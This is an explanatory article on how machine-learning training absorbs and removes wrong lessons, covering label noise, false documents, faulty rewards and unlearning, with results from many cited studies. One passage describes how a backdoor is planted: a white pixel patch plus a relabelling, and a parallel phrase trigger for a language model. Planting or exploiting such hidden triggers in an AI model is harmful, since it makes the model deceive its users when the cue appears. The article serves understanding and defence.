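# How AI training removes wrong lessons, and whether a separate correction stage helps

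## What counts as a wrong training signal, and what would removing it mean?

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the material it receives. Some of that material is wrong because people mislabel photographs, websites publish falsehoods, and the raters who score a chatbot's answers sometimes prefer a bad answer to a good one. A wrong training signal is any label, document, example or reward that teaches a model something false or unwanted.

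Developers can try to correct for such errors during the main training. They can also add a correction stage, a separate period of training meant to undo something the model has already learned. Judging either approach requires some idea of what the error did to the weights and what removing it would mean. A simple case is a language model that has learned that the capital of France is Berlin. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built such models by training existing language models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital.

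### The stages of training

A language model begins with random weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the procedure in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are then adjusted slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability next time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the aim as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log probability of each token given the tokens before it. This formula has no term for truth, so training treats a page that says the French capital is Berlin the same way as an encyclopaedia entry that says it is Paris.

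Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suited to practical applications. Many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, also called annealing, a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines midtraining as a stage between pretraining and post-training that keeps the pretraining objective. The model still predicts the next token, typically while the weight adjustments get smaller. Sources disagree about the stage's purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preparation for later stages rather than a source of new knowledge, but some developers also use it to improve general-knowledge answers. Because the objective is the same, the model can learn a falsehood from a false page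 in midtraining, just as it can in pretraining.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining and uses different material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers, though *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning models often skip this step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer assigns each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct.

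The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which gives a sense of the stages' relative sizes. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter model read about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion, less than 2% as many, in midtraining. A further 100 billion tokens trained it to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning together took about nine days.

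### What a training step does

All of these stages change the weights by the same kind of step:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the target. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate is a small constant that keeps each step short. If a training document contains "The capital of France is Berlin", the loss on the last word is −log P(Berlin), and the step raises the probability of Berlin. Because probabilities add up to one, the combined probability of all other candidates falls by the same amount.

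Nothing in this procedure deletes anything. One might hope to reverse a bad step by keeping a record of it and adding it back, but the arithmetic does not work out. Let g(D, w) stand for the gradient on document D at weights w, and η for the learning rate. A model with weights w₀ reads the false document F and then an ordinary document G:

w₁ = w₀ − η g(F, w₀)
w₂ = w₁ − η g(G, w₁)

Adding back the step for F leaves w₀ − η g(G, w₁). A model never trained on F would have w₀ − η g(G, w₀). The two differ because training computed the step for G at weights that F had already shifted, and the same is true of every later step. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence as one reason why models are hard to correct after training. It adds that training uses examples in random order, and that there is no efficient way to measure how a single example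 changed the weights of a complex model. A developer who saved a copy of the model before it was trained on the false document can go back to that copy, but loses everything the model has learned since.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and erase it. A model's weights contain no such entry. Developers can instead train the model further on data that doesn't contain the error (clean continued training) or on true statements that contradict it (truthful correction). They can also use an unlearning algorithm, which is designed to make the trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

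### Five kinds of error

A *wrong label* is the oldest and simplest case. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs in a standard ten-class set of small photographs. A *false document*, such as the Berlin page, is a text that a model learns by predicting it.

A *bad demonstration* enters training during supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model imitates the responses it receives at this stage. If an example answer sends a traveller to Berlin to see the French parliament, the model learns to give that sort of advice.

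A *faulty reward* can teach a wrong lesson without supplying any text to copy. Suppose that raters score a confident "Berlin" above a hesitant "Paris". Reinforcement learning then makes the confident error more common. Replacing the raters with a model does not remove the danger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such judges may pass on their own biases. However, reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces, and *What Broke & Why* points out that it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, whereas a false document can introduce "Berlin" to a model that would never have proposed it.

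A *planted trigger*, or backdoor, is a cue that someone puts into training data so that the model misbehaves only when the cue appears. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues took some training images, turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right corner, and relabelled those images as class zero. A model trained on this data classifies ordinary pictures normally but misclassifies those with the white patch. In the running example, the equivalent would be a model that answers "Paris" unless the question contains some odd phrase.

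Errors of any of these kinds can be random or systematic, and that distinction matters more for what training does with them. Suppose that half of the cat photographs in a ten-class collection carry wrong labels, spread evenly over the other nine classes. "Cat" is still the label on 50% of them, while each wrong class has under 6%. With errors spread this way, the true label stays the most common one until 90% of the labels are wrong. *Label Noise* (2024) describes the formal result, known as immunity, that when errors fall evenly, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the clean ones. This result concerns the best possible fit. A large network can still memorise individual wrong labels, and training methods for noisy labels try to prevent that.

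If all the wrong labels are "dog", "cat" loses its majority when 50% of the labels are wrong, the same point as in the swap by Goel and colleagues. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) adds that such errors are harder to handle because the wrong label is visually plausible.

False documents behave similarly. A hundred pages that all give Berlin as the capital mislead a model more consistently than a hundred pages that each give a different wrong city. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicting claims partly by how often each one appears and partly by how trustworthy its source looks. Faulty rewards also tend to be systematic, because the same scorer judges every answer. A planted trigger is systematic too, and it is especially hard to counter because honest photographs don't contain the white patch and so never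 contradict the lesson.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Researchers often say that a model "believes" a false statement. Here the word means that the model stably prefers one answer across wordings and uses, and it implies nothing about inner experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, under which a model believes a statement if it consistently asserts it when asked directly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and attributes a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. The same paper cautions that models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, and shift easily with context.

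Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with critics who say a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts sequences of words. They reply that these critics confuse the goal of training with the means by which a model reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief is more demanding than the one used here, since it requires the model to contain a representation of truth and use it when producing text.

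The requirement that a belief show up across *uses* matters because a model can repeat a false claim when asked directly without relying on it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases, but their answers in the game led to it in only 2.7–21.3%.

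The rule tolerates one wrong answer in seven, which explains part of this gap but not all of it. These models had also learned to say Berlin more thoroughly than they had learned to reason as if it were the capital. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, against 27–29% for models with truthful training.

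Training can also instil deeper errors. Slocum and colleagues trained models, each on tens of thousands of varied documents built around a single false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The models often applied these claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in debate. Claims that contradicted basic science were less robust. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

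### Outweighed, suppressed or removed

Suppose that a developer corrects the Berlin model and it now answers "Paris". Three different things may have happened.

The wrong answer may merely be *outweighed*, with both cities still strong candidates and Paris scoring higher. Tian and Rizoiu observed how narrow such a lead can be, though in models that were learning errors rather than unlearning them. After 500 false statements per country, their smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. But in those 15 the average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 units of log probability per token, or from odds of roughly a hundred million to one to about 1.2 to one. A test that checks only which answer ranks first would miss this change, but it showed up in the game, where these apparently intact facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice turned into the false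 capital.

*Suppression* means that the model no longer shows the wrong lesson although its weights still hold it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that, after unlearning, had largely stopped answering a question about the name of a fictitious author born in Kuwait City. When the experimenters supplied the opening of the answer, up to the word "is", the model filled in the correct name about 90% of the time. The unlearning had mostly disrupted how the model began its answer. Similarly, a model in which the wrong lesson that Berlin is the capital of France had been suppressed would not answer the question, but would still complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin".

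*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates the part of a model that builds an internal representation of the text from the part that turns it into words, and argues that changes to the second part can suppress an answer that the first part still holds. Some methods openly accept that the answer remains in the model. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, true removal often requires changing all the weights, and suppression is the more practical aim.

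*Removal* means that the weights no longer hold the wrong lesson, so nobody can recover it from them. The standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch without the bad data. Bourtoule and colleagues count unlearning as successful if training on everything and then unlearning the bad data produces the same distribution of models as training without that data. They compare distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can end in different weights, and runs on different data can end in the same weights. There are degrees between suppression and removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists a weakened but surviving representation as a separate outcome and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

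The reference model, which never read the false pages, would still give Berlin some small probability, because it would have seen Berlin described elsewhere as a capital city. Removal means returning to that level, and a probability of zero would itself be a trace of the correction. Writing about privacy, Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Removal also doesn't supply the correct answer. If the false pages had replaced every page that named the French capital, a model trained without them would have no particular reason to say Paris.

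Whether errors need such a strict standard is debatable. Bourtoule and colleagues wrote theirs for people who withdraw their personal data. They consider it far stricter than necessary for poisoned data, where repairing the lost accuracy would be enough. Goel and colleagues likewise judge a correction by whether the model gives right answers on the affected inputs and keeps its performance elsewhere. That seems to be what most users of the Berlin model would want. But a model whose error has only been outweighed or suppressed also gives right answers when the test uses wordings that the correction covered.

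Researchers mostly build reference models for small systems because full training runs are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the price of one complete run for Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million. The comparison also requires finding all of the bad data. Goel and colleagues observe that if developers have flagged only some of it, a model retrained without the flagged part can still learn the same error from the rest.

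## How do training methods cope with wrong labels?

Much of what researchers know about training on errors comes from image classification, because an experimenter can corrupt a chosen share of trusted labels and then check the trained model against the original labels. These experiments often use MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs for training, in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the −log P of the Berlin example with a class label in place of the next word.

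### Why random errors average out

Suppose 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are redrawn at random, with every class equally likely. Of 1,000 cat photographs, 200 keep their label and 800 get a random one, which is "cat" again for about 80 of them. About 28% of the photographs are then labeled "cat", and about 8% carry each of the other labels. A model that predicts the same probabilities for every cat photograph minimizes its cross-entropy by matching these percentages. It is far less confident than it should be, but it still correctly ranks "cat" first.

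During training, the random labels push the weights towards all ten classes about equally, so they roughly cancel out, leaving the push from the 200 untouched labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a smaller effective batch size, meaning each training step averages over fewer useful examples. Larger batches can partly make up for this.

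Wrong labels don't average out when they systematically confuse one class with another. Once more than half of the cats are labelled "dog", the model that best fits the labels classifies cats as dogs, and more data of the same kind only makes it match the wrong proportions more closely. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, relabelling some trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and swapping some cats with dogs. With 60% of the labels in these five classes flipped, a model that fit the labels perfectly would get those classes wrong and the other five right, for 50% accuracy. Their two networks scored 57.6% and 53.6%, compared with 85.0% and 89.0% when 20% were flipped.

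### Networks can memorise labels that make no sense

The averaging argument depends on the model treating all cat photographs alike, but a large network can fit each photograph separately. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, so a network could only memorize the labels. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on its training images but 9.78% on new images, about the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers did not adjust the training settings to make this easier, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

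In other tests, they corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted every version perfectly, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks had evidently learned whatever pattern was left and memorised the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the current reading, that a network's size and design alone cannot explain why it does well on new data.

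Rolnick and colleagues ran a different experiment, and their results appear to show the opposite. They kept all the original, correct labels and added random ones. With 100 random labels for every original one, only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, but a small network still classified 91% of new MNIST digits correctly. With ten random labels per original, a CIFAR-10 network scored 85%. With five, an ImageNet network had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

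Their design made memorisation difficult, because the same image usually appeared many times with contradictory labels. They tested whether this mattered by using new images for the wrong labels on a small part of MNIST, and the results hardly changed. The number of correct labels mattered more. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 at fifty to one. The network also tolerated errors that favoured particular classes, until the most common wrong label became nearly as common as the true one.

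Memorised labels can also affect what the network learns next. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random CIFAR-10 labels and then on fresh images with real labels. The first stage helped the second in some settings and hurt it in others. The harm came from later layers that had specialised in the random task.

### Clean patterns usually come first

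Networks usually learn the general pattern in the data faster than they learn the wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, corrupted 20–80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the errors. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of CIFAR-10 labels at random and tracked the mislabelled images. Their network at first predicted the true class for many of these images, but later predicted the wrong labels they had been given.

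The size of each push on the weights explains why a network learns the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. With cross-entropy, the push on the score for "cat" is the label (1 for cat, 0 otherwise) minus the model's current probability for "cat". Suppose 100 cat photographs include 60 labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog". When the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the correct labels push the score up by 60 × 0.9 = 54 and the wrong ones push it down by 40 × 0.1 = 4. At a probability of 0.6, the two pushes are both 24 and cancel out. A network that treated all the photographs alike would stop there. To lower the loss further, it has to memorise which 40 are mislabelled and raise the probability of "dog" for those.

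Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear model. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves a related result for large networks under certain assumptions about the data. Such a network fits only the correct labels in the first few steps, and its weights must move far from their starting values before it can fit the wrong ones.

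Networks do not always fit clean labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first, and that a small network did the same on MNIST. These networks used the whole training set at every step (full-batch training). Networks usually train on a small random sample (a mini-batch) at each step, so this counterexample may have little bearing on ordinary training. It does show that early learning depends on how the network trains as well as on the data.

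### Stopping early

The simplest way to use this order is early stopping. A developer measures accuracy on held-out images after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the weights from the peak. This relies on the network learning clean patterns first and on the held-out labels being good enough to reveal the peak. Stopping early also keeps the network from learning correct examples that take longer. If most cats are labelled "dog", it only preserves the wrong pattern. Developers can also slow memorisation, and Arpit and colleagues had the most success doing this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

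Liu and colleagues proposed a way to continue training past the peak. For each image they keep a running average *t* of the network's past predictions, and they add a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ log(1 − p·t)

Here *p* is the current prediction, p·t measures how closely it agrees with the average, and λ sets the strength of the term. Agreement lowers the loss. The added term counteracts the push towards the wrong label on mislabelled images and keeps the push towards the right label from fading on correctly labelled ones. The network is in effect learning from its own earlier predictions, so the method fails where those predictions were wrong.

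### Losses that limit the effect of a surprising label

Cross-entropy changes the model most on examples where the model gives the label a low probability, and many of those labels are wrong. Mean absolute error, which for classification amounts to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label, makes those changes smaller. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a loss noise-tolerant if the best model under noisy labels is also the best under clean ones, and shows that mean absolute error meets a sufficient condition for this.

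In the ten-class example, the probabilities add up to one, so the values of 1 − p over the ten classes always add up to nine. A label drawn at random therefore has an average loss of 0.9, whatever the model predicts. With 80% of labels redrawn, the average loss on a cat photograph is 0.2 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × 0.9, where p is now the probability of "cat". This is lowest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.28. The second term is constant only if the errors are spread evenly over the classes.

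In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) found that mean absolute error can perform poorly on challenging datasets. They proposed a compromise between it and cross-entropy, which *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) writes as (1 − p^q)/q. This becomes cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and is mean absolute error at q = 1. For a label with a probability of 1%, cross-entropy pushes the label's score up by 0.99, mean absolute error by about 0.01, and the compromise with q = 0.7 by about 0.04. An untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 1%, so with mean absolute error it learns very slowly even from correct labels. A loss that largely ignores low-probability labels also slows learning from examples that are correct but unusual.

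### Training only on low-loss examples

If a network learns clean patterns first, mislabelled examples should have a higher loss early in training. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes this small-loss hypothesis as a cornerstone of many methods. However, a network that picks its own training examples will tend to reinforce its own mistakes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains two networks with different starting weights. Each network selects the images with the lowest loss in a mini-batch, and the other network trains on only those. The networks keep nearly every image in the first epochs, but over ten epochs the share they drop rises to the estimated share of wrong labels. If that estimate is 45%, each network ends up training on 55% of every batch.

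Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 45% of every class relabelled as one particular other class. Ordinary training reached 49.50% accuracy and co-teaching reached 72.62%. When half the labels were wrong but the errors were spread evenly across the other classes, the figures were 48.87% and 74.02%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, co-teaching helped much less with the first kind of error, raising accuracy from 31.99% to 34.81%.

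The method needs an estimate of the noise rate, and its accuracy depends heavily on that estimate. On MNIST with 45% concentrated errors, dropping exactly 45% of the examples gave 87.63% accuracy. Dropping 1.25 times that share raised accuracy to 97.89%, probably because it removed errors that the lower rate had missed, but dropping 1.5 times that share reduced accuracy to 69.47%.

The most serious weakness is that a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a rare or difficult example with a right one. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different starting points and found that, with real data, many examples were repeatedly misclassified. Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "cat", of which 200 show something else and 20 show hairless cats. Early in training the network has seen few images like the hairless cats, so their loss is high and they tend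 to be discarded along with the errors. The network then can't learn from them, and their loss stays high. Overall accuracy can hide this damage, since hairless cats are rare in the test set too. Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that the selected examples tend to be easy ones, from which the network learns little more, and may not be varied enough.

Selection also backfires when most labels in a class are wrong in the same way. If 60% of cats carry the label "dog", the correctly labelled cats are the surprising ones, so the networks discard them.

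### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

When developers know which confusions occur, they can build them into the loss. A noise transition matrix, T, lists how often each true class receives each label. With two classes and 20% flips in both directions it looks like this:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Patrini and colleagues use it in two ways. *Forward* correction converts the network's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the noisy label, and compares those with the label in the data. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat. The chance of seeing the label "cat" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the chance of seeing "dog" is 0.26. If the label is "dog", the loss is −log 0.26 = 1.35, instead of the uncorrected −log 0.1 = 2.30. A network that is 100% certain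 about every cat gives the label "cat" a probability of 80%, which is exactly how often cats have that label in the data, so training doesn't make it less certain.

*Backward* correction uses the inverse of the matrix to change the loss. For a photograph labelled "cat", the corrected loss is 4/3 of the ordinary loss for "cat" minus 1/3 of the loss for "dog". For one labelled "dog", the two classes are swapped. Since 80% of cat photographs are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog", the loss for "dog" cancels on average (−0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0), leaving the ordinary loss for "cat". If half the labels are flipped, the matrix has no inverse, because the labels carry no information about the class.

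When more than 50% of labels are flipped, they become informative again if it is known that most are wrong. Forward correction with the true matrix can therefore recover classes in which most labels are wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 60% flips, it raised the two networks' accuracy from 57.6% and 53.6% to 84.5% and 87.6%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 17.1% to 68.4%.

Developers rarely know the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues also estimated it. They first trained a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they then found an image that the network assigned to it with very high confidence, and used the network's probabilities for that image as the class's row of the matrix. This assumes that every class has some unmistakable examples and that the network has learned the noisy proportions accurately instead of memorising individual labels. With estimated matrices, the CIFAR-10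 scores at 60% flips were 74.8% and 77.6%, but the CIFAR-100 score was 15.9%, lower than without correction. A bad estimate can even push accuracy below chance. When Han and colleagues applied forward correction with an estimated matrix to their 45% concentrated errors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.61%, whereas guessing would give 10%.

The matrix also assumes that errors depend only on the class, but annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a cat than a sharp one.

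Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 and took most of the figures for older methods from Zhang and Sabuncu. The middle column matches the worked example with 28% true labels.

| Method | 40% redrawn at random | 80% redrawn at random | 40% flipped to similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 81.9% | 53.8% | 80.1% |
| Forward correction | 83.3% | 54.6% | 83.6% |
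| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 64.1% | 76.7% |
| Early-learning term | 89.2% | 73.9% | 90.1% |

Generalised cross-entropy, the compromise loss, helps when label errors are random but makes results worse when they are systematic. Ordinary training misclassifies nearly half of new images even in the middle column, where the best fit is always right.

Results on real errors are less encouraging. Clothing1M contains a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. Patrini and colleagues trained networks on it and got 68.94% accuracy with ordinary training and 69.84% with forward correction. They then trained the corrected network further on 50,000 photographs with clean labels, and it reached 80.38%, compared with 75.19% for a network trained only on the clean set. The clean labels improved accuracy far more than the corrected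 loss did. The experiment does not show that the clean labels had to come in a separate, later stage, because it includes no comparable network trained on both sets together.

### Finding bad labels with confident learning

Developers can also look for mislabelled examples and remove them before the final training run. *Confident Learning* (2019) presents a method that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate the joint distribution of given and true labels. This is a table that might show that 4% of a collection consists of cats labelled "dog". The method flags examples that the classifier confidently assigns to a class other than their given label, and the developer trains again without them. The classifier must not have memorised the labels it is used to check, because it would then repeat them. The method found label errors in ImageNet, MNIST and a set of Amazon reviews,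 all of which are widely used.

Unlike co-teaching, confident learning produces a list of suspect labels that people can inspect, so a rare but correct example has some chance of being kept. The list still reflects the classifier's weaknesses. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the CIFAR-10 images that confident learning flagged with those whose labels people found doubtful, and the two sets did not match well.

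### Do these findings hold for language models?

Pretraining has already taught a language model much of what the labels in fine-tuning are supposed to teach, but early learning still occurs. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from examples that included wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They first learned to add and only later memorised the wrong sums. By the end they reproduced nearly all of those errors but still answered new sums almost perfectly.

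Larger doses of error do cause damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers three models that learned to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with some of the labels reversed:

| Model | Clean labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
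| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels reversed than with none, so any single figure here may be unreliable. Overall, as in the image experiments, mild noise lowers accuracy only a little, and accuracy falls sharply as the share of wrong labels approaches half. With 40% reversed, the majority label was still right, so a model that fit the labels as well as possible would have lost no accuracy.

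Scattered errors did not reliably average out either. When the experimenters replaced 40% of the correct answers in a question-answering task with random ones from elsewhere in the data, Qwen2's score fell from 68.0 to 49.7. Doing the same in a translation task lowered its score by only about two points.

The same paper reviews earlier work on BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tune as a classifier. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT withstood artificial label errors but got substantially worse when the errors depended on the individual text, as real ones do. This is probably the most important limit on the older findings, since so many of them come from experiments that flipped labels by a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning only a small number of added weights limits memorisation and is generally more robust than fine-tuning all of the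 model's weights. That protection is evidently partial, since Qwen2 was trained this way.

Some newer remedies adapt older ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites work on finding names in text with labels written by a language model. In that work, weighting the loss differently for different types of error gained 0.8 to 2.0 points at 15–40% noise. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) uses two small models to pick out doubtful examples and a large language model to relabel them. This could save rare but correct examples that low-loss selection discards, if the large model recognises them. But a single model that relabels everything will tend to repeat the same mistake on examples that are difficult in the same way, so it could replace scattered human errors with systematic ones.

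## Do false facts fade with further training, or must the truth be taught?

The methods for handling wrong labels work while a model is still learning, but developers often discover a false fact only after the model has learned it. They can then continue training on data that doesn't contain the error and hope the error fades, or train on true statements that contradict it.

### A toy model with two answers

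Suppose that a model can name only two cities as the capital of France, and that a single adjustable number, z, decides between them. This number is the log odds of the false answer:

z = log (P(Berlin) / P(Paris))

At z = 4, the odds favour Berlin by about 55 to one, which gives it a probability of 98%. If p is the probability of Berlin, the loss on a true example is −log(1 − p), and the gradient of this loss with respect to z is simply p. With a learning rate of η, each true example has this effect:

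new z = old z − η × p

A text that doesn't mention the French capital has no term that depends on z, so it leaves z unchanged. In this model, the false answer never fades on its own, however long training lasts. With a learning rate of 0.5, ten true examples are enough to put Paris ahead:

| True examples seen | Log odds of Berlin | Probability of Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 84% |
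| 10 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 20 | −1.58 | 17% |
| 50 | −2.93 | 5% |

The steps shrink as Berlin becomes less likely, and it takes about 210 examples to bring its probability down to 1%. Training on the truth therefore changes the model's top answer quickly, but the correct answer's lead over Berlin grows slowly.

A false example raises z by η × (1 − p). If a share s of the examples is false, the average change is η × (s − p), which is zero when p equals s. So the toy model ends up giving Berlin a probability equal to Berlin's share of the examples, just as the earlier image classifier matched the proportions of its labels.

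In a real language model, the weights that store the French capital also store many other facts. Training on text about other subjects can therefore strengthen or weaken the false answer, and correcting it can damage accurate knowledge. The model may also have learned other things that depend on the false fact, such as where the French parliament meets, and making "Paris" a more likely answer to one question doesn't necessarily change them.

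### How facts fade during pretraining

An older experiment shows that facts fade in pretraining when nothing repeats them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, and resumed their training with 120 added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical wording or paraphrased differently each time. Ordinary pretraining then continued.

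Each time a model saw an invented fact, the fact's log probability rose within a few steps, and the gain then shrank until the model saw the fact again. A model acquires a fact when these gains build up faster than they fade. The share of the gain that survived fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps that followed, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed sharply. A model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

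The models gained more from identical copies of a passage than from paraphrases, but they forgot what they learned from the copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had similar effects. Their ability to combine facts from several sentences of a passage grew most slowly and generally faded most slowly.

Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if it recurs within some maximum interval. If the gaps are longer, the model loses each gain before the next arrives, and no amount of pretraining will teach it the fact. Errors that appear on only a few obscure pages should fade in the same way, but a popular myth recurs often enough for the model to learn it. The interval also depends on how training is run, since models forgot faster when each training step used one-sixteenth as many examples.

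These results don't transfer directly to the Berlin model, because the invented facts had no true counterparts and each appeared at most ten times in training.

### How much false text it takes

When training texts include both true and false versions of a fact, the proportion of each matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts. They paired each fact with a plausible false version, such as Marseille being the capital of France. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the share of texts that contained the false one.

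| Share of false texts | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

A further 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. Excluding those, very roughly 10% of answers were false when the share of false text was 10%, and a little over 40% were false when it was 50%. This is close to the toy model's prediction, although the toy model gives a probability for one fact and these figures are averages over many. As the share of false text rose, the models mostly exchanged right answers for wrong ones and did not become noticeably less decisive.

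The models' preferences often stayed stable for long periods and then flipped suddenly. With entirely false text, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of 12,000 steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that the false associations stay latent until exposure reaches a critical level. Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. In the toy model, z changes gradually, but the top answer changes all at once when z crosses zero.

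The false lessons were also partly tied to English, the language of the texts that taught them. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false ones from the texts.

A 10% share of false text in this experiment is much more concentrated than it sounds, because the training texts covered only these 52 facts. In an ordinary corpus, if 10% of the text about the French capital were false, that false text would be a tiny fraction of the whole.

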